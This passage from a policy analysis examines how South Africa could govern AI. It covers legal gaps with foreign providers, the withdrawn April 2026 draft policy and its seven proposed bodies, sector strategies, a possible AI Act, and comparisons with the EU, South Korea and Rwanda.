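The teacher can ask the company to correct or delete the false information, because POPIA requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. If the company does nothing, the teacher can complain to the Regulator or sue. But POPIA covers an organisation based abroad only if it uses "automated or non-automated means" in South Africa to process the information. Renting servers in Johannesburg would probably count, but it is much less certain that the customer's own phone would. The teacher could also sue for defamation.

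The injured user has a claim under the Consumer Protection Act, which applies wherever the supplier has its main office. The user would have to persuade a court that the chatbot was a defective product and that its advice caused the injury. The National Consumer Commission can investigate a complaint, but only a court can award damages. If a South African company had sold access to the chatbot in its own app, the user could sue that company as a retailer or distributor, which would be much easier.

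For both people, the main obstacle is enforcement. A South African court generally needs a basis for jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, such as its consent or property in the country. In 2004 the family of the composer Solomon Linda met this requirement in a copyright case by having a court attach Disney's South African trade marks. A small AI company may own nothing in the country. Even a claimant who wins might have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The Regulator would have trouble too, because under POPIA a notice of a fine must be delivered by hand.

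The FSCA raised a wider version of this problem in a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks. Most leading models come from a few jurisdictions, and the FSCA wrote that this creates a "sovereignty dimension" for regulators in developing countries. A national policy cannot solve that problem alone, because it would not give South African courts power over a company abroad.

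### The gaps that remain

Regulators can close some of the remaining gaps with powers they already have, such as the Information Regulator's power to issue binding codes of conduct. Closing the rest requires either legislation or instructions from Cabinet to its own departments.

| Gap | What exists now | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Rules for medical devices and automated financial advice | Policy, for systems the state buys; legislation for most others |
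| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build on | No specific duties | Legislation |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Duties to report data breaches and, in finance, serious cyber incidents | Policy, for departments; legislation for most companies |
| Token human review | Section 71 covers only "solely" automated decisions | A code or guidance in part; an amendment to POPIA for certainty |
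| Foreign providers with no local office | Laws that are hard to enforce abroad | Legislation, for example requiring a local representative |
| Financial loss where nobody can prove fault | Damages under POPIA, if the provider broke that Act | Legislation |
| Officials' use of AI | Separate rules in some bodies | Policy |
| Overlap between regulators | Case-by-case cooperation | Policy, unless their legal powers must change |

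The gap in incident reporting makes the other gaps harder to judge. If a hospital's AI system misses tumours without exposing anyone's data, the duty to report data breaches does not apply. Regulators might not learn of the fault until several patients have complained, and other hospitals could keep using the same system in the meantime.

A finished policy could therefore close two of the eight gaps largely by itself, and parts of two more. Parliament can amend POPIA without waiting for the policy.

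### What law firms advise

Law firms are telling clients to prepare now. Fasken advised employers in March, before the draft was gazetted, to write workplace AI policies and assess the risks of the tools their staff use. After the withdrawal, DLA Piper recommended continued spending on compliance, guided by existing South African law and international practice. Michalsons said the country was in a "holding pattern" and urged organisations to set up an AI governance programme. It sells such programmes, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. In a separate note on finance, Michalsons said current regulations address many AI risks but that firms need stronger monitoring and better human oversight.

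The advice is sensible even if the redraft is completely different. A company that records which systems make decisions, what data they use and who can overrule them will be better able to answer a complaint under section 71 or justify its results to an equality court. Adopting the withdrawn draft's detailed requirements would be riskier, because the new text may drop them.

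## Three designs for governing AI

South African officials and MPs have discussed three ways a new policy or Act could fill the gaps in existing law. DCDT's April draft would have created seven national bodies. Under a plan reported in July 2026, the government would issue guidelines and each sector would write its own AI strategy. In November the portfolio committee considered a dedicated AI Act. DCDT has published a full text only for the first design, so its faults are much easier to find than the others'.

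### The April draft's pillars and risk levels

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies organised the draft around six pillars, which cover far more than regulation.

| Pillar | Examples of what it proposed |
|---|---|
| Capacity and talent development | AI teaching from the first years of school to university; shared supercomputers |
| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Start-up accelerators, tax breaks and direct state purchases from small firms |
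| Responsible governance | Cybersecurity, data protection and a code of conduct for AI professionals |
| Ethical and inclusive AI | Bias testing, human rights impact assessments and several new oversight bodies |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | Live translation between the 12 official languages; digital archives of indigenous art and music |
| Human-centred deployment | Human control of AI systems, understandable decisions and AI in the public service |

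The drafters sometimes recorded a disagreement without settling it. For example, they recommended foreign cloud services to save electricity, then added "a contrary view" that relying on these services would put sensitive South African data at risk.

For regulation, the April draft borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The EU bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbots and some other systems must tell people they are dealing with AI, and most remaining uses carry no new duties. The April draft would likewise have combined strict rules for high-risk systems with lighter "proportional controls" elsewhere. It gave healthcare, credit scoring, law enforcement, water systems and energy grids as examples of high-risk settings, but did not fix a complete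 list. The law firm Michalsons noted that the draft left others to decide which uses were high-risk.

One sentence conflicts with this approach by calling for mandatory gender and human rights impact assessments "for all AI systems". Read literally, this would require a shop to assess its spam filter. The requirement is probably meant mainly for high-risk systems, which the same sentence singles out, but a company could not be sure from the text.

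The draft spread the work over three financial years:

- In 2025/26, DCDT would finish the policy and publish draft rules against unacceptable risks.
- In 2026/27, it would publish guidelines and bring in the main rules for high-risk uses. Sectors would adopt their strategies, and work would begin on designing and funding the new institutions.
- In 2027/28, everything else would take effect.

The first of those years ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before DCDT gazetted the draft, so the deadline for finishing the policy in 2025/26 had already passed when the public first read the timetable. In the second year, rules for high-risk AI would have started while DCDT was still looking for money for the body meant to enforce them.

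### Seven bodies and what the draft left open

| Proposed body | Its job | Left open in the description |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate policy and track progress | Its legal form, and which other bodies it might house |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce" standards on bias, privacy and fairness | Where its power to enforce would come from |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates | How it would share this work with existing regulators |
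| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI decisions and obtain redress | Whether companies would have to obey its rulings |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when liability is hard to determine | Who would pay into it |
| National AI Safety Institute | Study AI safety and write guidelines | Whether anyone would have to follow the guidelines |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track the efficiency of services across government and society | Whose data it would collect, and under what law |

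Brainstorm, an ITWeb magazine, counted six new "regulatory-type" bodies. It may have left out the monitoring centre, which would use AI to monitor services and has little to do with regulating AI. The centre deserves more attention than it has had. Its stated scope was "each sector of government and society", and a system that gathers data so widely could be one of the riskiest uses of AI in the country.

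The draft gave the regulator two names. The list of new bodies calls it the AI Regulatory Authority, but the next section says that the policy will establish an "AI Regulatory Council". This may be a slip, but a council often only gives advice, whereas an authority usually has powers of its own, so a company could not tell which kind of regulator it would face. A later passage also calls for "an independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes systems, although the draft had already given the Authority that job.

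Legal form was just as unsettled. The Ethics Board could have been a non-profit company under government influence or a more independent one with some public funding. Under either form, it could not fine anyone unless Parliament gave it the power. The entry for the Commission discusses the same two forms in nearly the same words and refers to "the Board", so it seems someone copied the text without deciding what the Commission should be.

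The superfund had the most serious design problem. The drafters modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which pays people injured in crashes from a levy on petrol and diesel. That fund has for years owed much more than it owns. It also generally pays only when the claimant shows that a driver was at fault, even if the driver fled and nobody can identify them. The superfund was meant for cases where fault is hard to establish, so keeping this rule would exclude the people it was created to help. Without the rule, it would attract many more claims and need more money, and there is no obvious point at which to collect a levy on AI, as there is with fuel sales.

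The best argument for the April draft is that it covered harm from prevention to compensation. A regulator would test risky systems before people relied on them, an ombudsperson would hear complaints, and a fund would compensate victims who could not get compensation through a lawsuit. Neither of the other designs, as publicly described so far, offers victims as much.

The main objection is duplication. Brainstorm criticised the draft for creating new bodies while also giving AI work to existing regulators such as the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications. For example, the Ethics Board, the Regulatory Authority and the existing Human Rights Commission would all have dealt with bias, and DCDT would have overseen compliance. A job applicant rejected by a biased system would have had to work out which office to approach,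 and the employer might have received different instructions from each.

The draft did allow the Commission to "house" some of the other bodies, so the seven names might have meant three or four organisations. DCDT could have answered much of the criticism by deciding which bodies the Commission would house.

### The sector approach reported in July

The TechCentral headline on van Rooyen's report of 29 July called the plan for sectors to write their own strategies a "radical rethink". It is unclear whether the plan came from Malatsi, his officials or the expert panel. That affects how firm it was, since the panel can only advise. It is also unclear whether the plan still guides the redraft. Ntshavheni said in November that officials were still discussing guidelines or a policy framework, which suggested that the lighter approach was still under consideration but had not been chosen.

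The April draft already included sector strategies, due in 2026/27. Working groups would have prepared them for manufacturing, energy, transport and other sectors. The sectors would have worked under national rules for high-risk systems, with a national regulator to audit them. DCDT would have monitored the strategies and stepped in when sectors disagreed. The July plan differs in the centre's role, which is to provide guidelines. This does not necessarily mean that all seven bodies have been dropped, because a national regulator could also audit companies against sector strategies.

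A light centre was not new either. Daily Maverick (2025) reported in October that an official named Sondlo had said of the coming policy, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy." Each sector would choose from options such as risk-based frameworks and guardrails, and government bodies would coordinate between sectors. Six months later, the April draft listed legislation as an option and proposed a regulator. The July plan therefore looks like a return to the department's earlier thinking, which makes "radical rethink" an exaggeration, at least when the plan is compared with what officials were saying the year before.

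The plan's main advantage is that people who know a field also know how AI is likely to fail in it. A credit model can treat a poor neighbourhood as a bad risk, and a tool that reads X-rays can go wrong because a clinic uses an old scanner. One national checklist would probably handle both problems badly. Sector regulators can also start sooner if they already have the power to make rules, as the financial regulators did with their discussion paper on AI.

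A weakness of sector strategies is that much AI does not belong to a single sector. A mine, a supermarket and a bank might all buy the same program for sorting job applications, and three strategies could impose three standards on it. A general-purpose chatbot might fall under none of them. A careless company could also ignore guidelines that are not backed by an Act. A "sector" could mean a government department, a regulator or an industry association. If it means an industry association, companies will write their own rules.

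Cabinet's instructions in June may limit how far DCDT can go in this direction. SAnews quoted Ntshavheni as saying that the reworked policy should establish "national standards on the ethical use of AI". Guidelines could satisfy that if every sector had to meet the same minimum, but not if each sector could choose which ones to follow.

### The AI Act raised in November

TechCentral and Whitehead reported on 24 November that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. It is unclear who proposed the Act, what it would contain, or whether it would wait for the national policy.

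DCDT had already suggested in August 2024 that the finished policy might lead to an Act, according to TechCentral. The April draft divided AI into applications, the models beneath them, and the infrastructure on which the models run. Legislation would start with applications, where the draft said people's safety and rights were most affected. Such an Act would place duties on an employer that uses a hiring tool before placing any on the company that trained the model.

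The department plans to put the policy before legislation, but the Constitution does not require that order. A committee of the National Assembly may introduce a bill, so MPs could start while DCDT is still writing the policy. But only the finance minister may introduce a bill that imposes a national tax or levy, so the committee could not create a superfund with its own levy without the Treasury's support.

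The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni, had seemed to favour a smaller change a few months earlier. In her July speech, as Mzekandaba reported, she said that existing oversight institutions were "sufficient and just need to be better coordinated". She wanted to coordinate them through a forum of ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Film and Publication Board and the body that manages .za internet addresses. She also said that South Africa did not have the luxury of waiting for a perfect regulatory framework. Her views are compatible with an Act that imposes new duties and leaves an existing regulator to enforce them, but they fit poorly with one that creates several new institutions.

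Sangoni also gave what she called the "reasoning governance gap" as a reason for new law. She said that current laws deal well with what goes into an AI system, such as personal data, and with what comes out, such as labels on AI-made content, but largely leave out how the system gets from one to the other. She is right that existing law barely covers this step, but regulating it directly would be difficult. Even developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular answer, and a model's own account of its reasoning may be wrong. Parliament would do better to require developers to test how often a system fails and for whom, because an inspector can check those results without understanding every step inside the model.

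An Act can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. Parliament could use one to close the gaps in existing law that need legislation, such as the lack of a duty to report serious failures.

The usual objection to an AI Act is that technology changes faster than law. Parliament can deal with much of that by putting broad duties in the Act and leaving technical details to regulations, which a minister can change more easily. Delay in bringing the Act into force is a greater concern. Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020 and organisations then had another year to comply, a total wait of nearly eight years. On the same schedule, an AI Act passed in 2028 would become fully enforceable around 2036.

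### One hospital tool under each design

Suppose a public hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and moves patients who probably have tuberculosis to the front of the queue. A woman with the disease gets a low score. Staff send her home, and she returns a month later with severe lung damage.

| | April draft | Sector strategies | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | DCDT and the new national bodies, with a health strategy beneath them | Health authorities, following national guidelines | Parliament, with details in regulations |
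| Who checks the tool | The AI Regulatory Authority, and perhaps a separate certifier | The health products regulator, under its existing powers | Whichever regulator the Act names |
| Who pays for the harm | The hospital or supplier if liability is clear, or the superfund if it is not | The hospital or supplier, under existing law | The same, unless the Act adds insurance or liability without fault |

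Under the April draft, the patient would have had the most rights on paper. The draft classed healthcare as a high-risk setting, so the tool would have needed bias tests and certification. The hospital would have had to name an official responsible for it, and tell patients in plain language when an automated decision affected them. She could have taken her complaint to the ombudsperson.

The draft proposed a National AI Regulatory Forum, run by DCDT, to coordinate regulators. Its seven members would have been ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank, the FSCA, CSIR and the trade department. The health products regulator was not included, although the draft made healthcare a priority sector for AI. Sangoni's proposed forum has no health member either. Whatever design the country adopts should include one.

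The draft also handled patients' data inconsistently. It called for strict compliance with POPIA, including the Act's special rules on health information, but elsewhere stated that local personal data "must be treated as a public good". A company seeking chest X-rays to train a model could have cited the second passage, and a hospital refusing to hand them over could have cited the first. POPIA would prevail over a policy, but hospital managers should be able to learn that from the policy itself.

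The sector approach is likely to produce the best rules for this tool. Suppose 100 people with tuberculosis have X-rays. A tool that detects 90% of cases would miss 10 of them. If it was trained on foreign X-rays, it might detect only 80% in South Africa, where many patients also have HIV or scars from earlier infections, and so miss 20. Doctors who treat tuberculosis would know to ask for a local trial before the hospital relied on the tool's score, and for regular checks afterwards.

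Better rules alone would not pay for the woman's treatment. She would still have to sue the provincial health department for negligence or the supplier for a defective product. But if the strategy told hospitals to have a doctor review low scores and this hospital did not, she could use that in court as evidence of negligence.

An AI Act could do more for her, but only if Parliament included the necessary provisions. It might require suppliers of high-risk medical AI to carry insurance that pays without proof of fault. It might also require the hospital to report the missed case to a regulator, which could then warn every other hospital that uses the tool. The proposal has no public text, so neither provision can count in its favour yet.

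### Which design the country can staff

All three designs need people who can examine an AI system and judge whether its maker's claims about it are true. Malatsi has admitted that the government lacks the capability to lead on AI policy, and auditing AI models requires scarcer skills than writing policy about them. Seven new bodies would compete for those people with one another, existing regulators and banks that can pay more.

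The April draft put off the question of funding until its second year. If each of the seven bodies had only 30 staff, at an average cost of R1 million a year per employee, together they would cost roughly R210 million a year before rent, computers or any payments from the superfund. The real figure could be much lower if the Commission housed several of them, or higher if the monitoring centre ran large systems of its own.

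Leaving the work to sector regulators avoids the cost of new institutions, but those regulators would still need AI expertise. Britain took a similar approach, and in February 2024 its government set aside £10 million (about R240 million at the time) to build its regulators' AI skills. If a dozen South African regulators each tried to hire three or four specialists, most would probably fail.

The withdrawn draft briefly proposed a better idea, "shared audit infrastructure" and joint teams drawn from several regulators. One group of perhaps 20 specialists could test an X-ray tool for the health regulator one month and a credit model for the FSCA the next. The regulator with expertise in the field would still make the decision. On the same assumptions, this would cost about a tenth of the R210 million in salaries, and it could work under any of the three designs.

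### What other countries have found

Sangoni said in July that only 33 of 178 countries had enacted AI legislation, which puts South Africa in the majority without it. Most of the 33, she said, were in the European Union, whose 27 members share one AI Act. On her figures, only about six countries elsewhere had passed their own laws, so most of the world's experience with AI legislation comes from a single, very long law.

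The EU's Act has been slow to take effect. It entered into force in August 2024, its bans applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. But technical standards were late, and many member states had been slow to appoint their regulators. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An X-ray tool that counts as a medical device would fall under the later date, four years after the Act entered into force.

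The EU's Act also doesn't provide compensation for patients. Europeans will rely on a separate law on defective products, which covers software and which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026. A South African Act that copied only the EU's risk levels would leave the woman in the hospital example with only the lawsuits she can already bring.

South Korea has moved faster with a lighter law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it was promulgated. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, including some uses in healthcare, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. The government is giving companies at least a year before it imposes fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a small sum for a large technology company. But the requirement for a local representative would address one of South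 Africa's worst gaps, foreign providers that nobody in the country can reach, and Parliament could copy it in a few clauses.

Rwanda's government approved a national AI policy in 2023 without an AI Act. ISS African Futures' *South Africa’s AI dilemma* credited the policy with fostering innovation, but this is difficult to verify because Rwanda was courting technology companies before 2023. In May 2026, DLA Piper still listed Rwanda among the few African countries with an adopted policy, alongside Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia. South Africa started work on its policy three years before Rwanda approved one. Rwanda's example shows that a government can set its direction on AI without first building a large set of regulators, but it offers little evidence on how well people are protected.

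These cases favour a modest start over either a full set of institutions or a comprehensive Act. The EU has far more money and expertise than South Africa but still had to postpone its main rules. South Africa could let sector regulators write rules for health, finance and other fields they understand, with one national minimum standard so that nobody can simply pick the easiest rules. A shared audit team would help enforce them.

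That would still leave companies outside any regulated sector with no new duties. Parliament could pass a short Act for them, covering incident reports, local representatives for foreign providers and basic testing of high-risk systems. The committee could begin drafting it before March 2027, because those duties don't depend on whether the redraft proposes seven new bodies or none. Compensation without fault would take longer, because the Treasury would first have to decide who should pay, and the Road Accident Fund's debts give it good reason to be careful.
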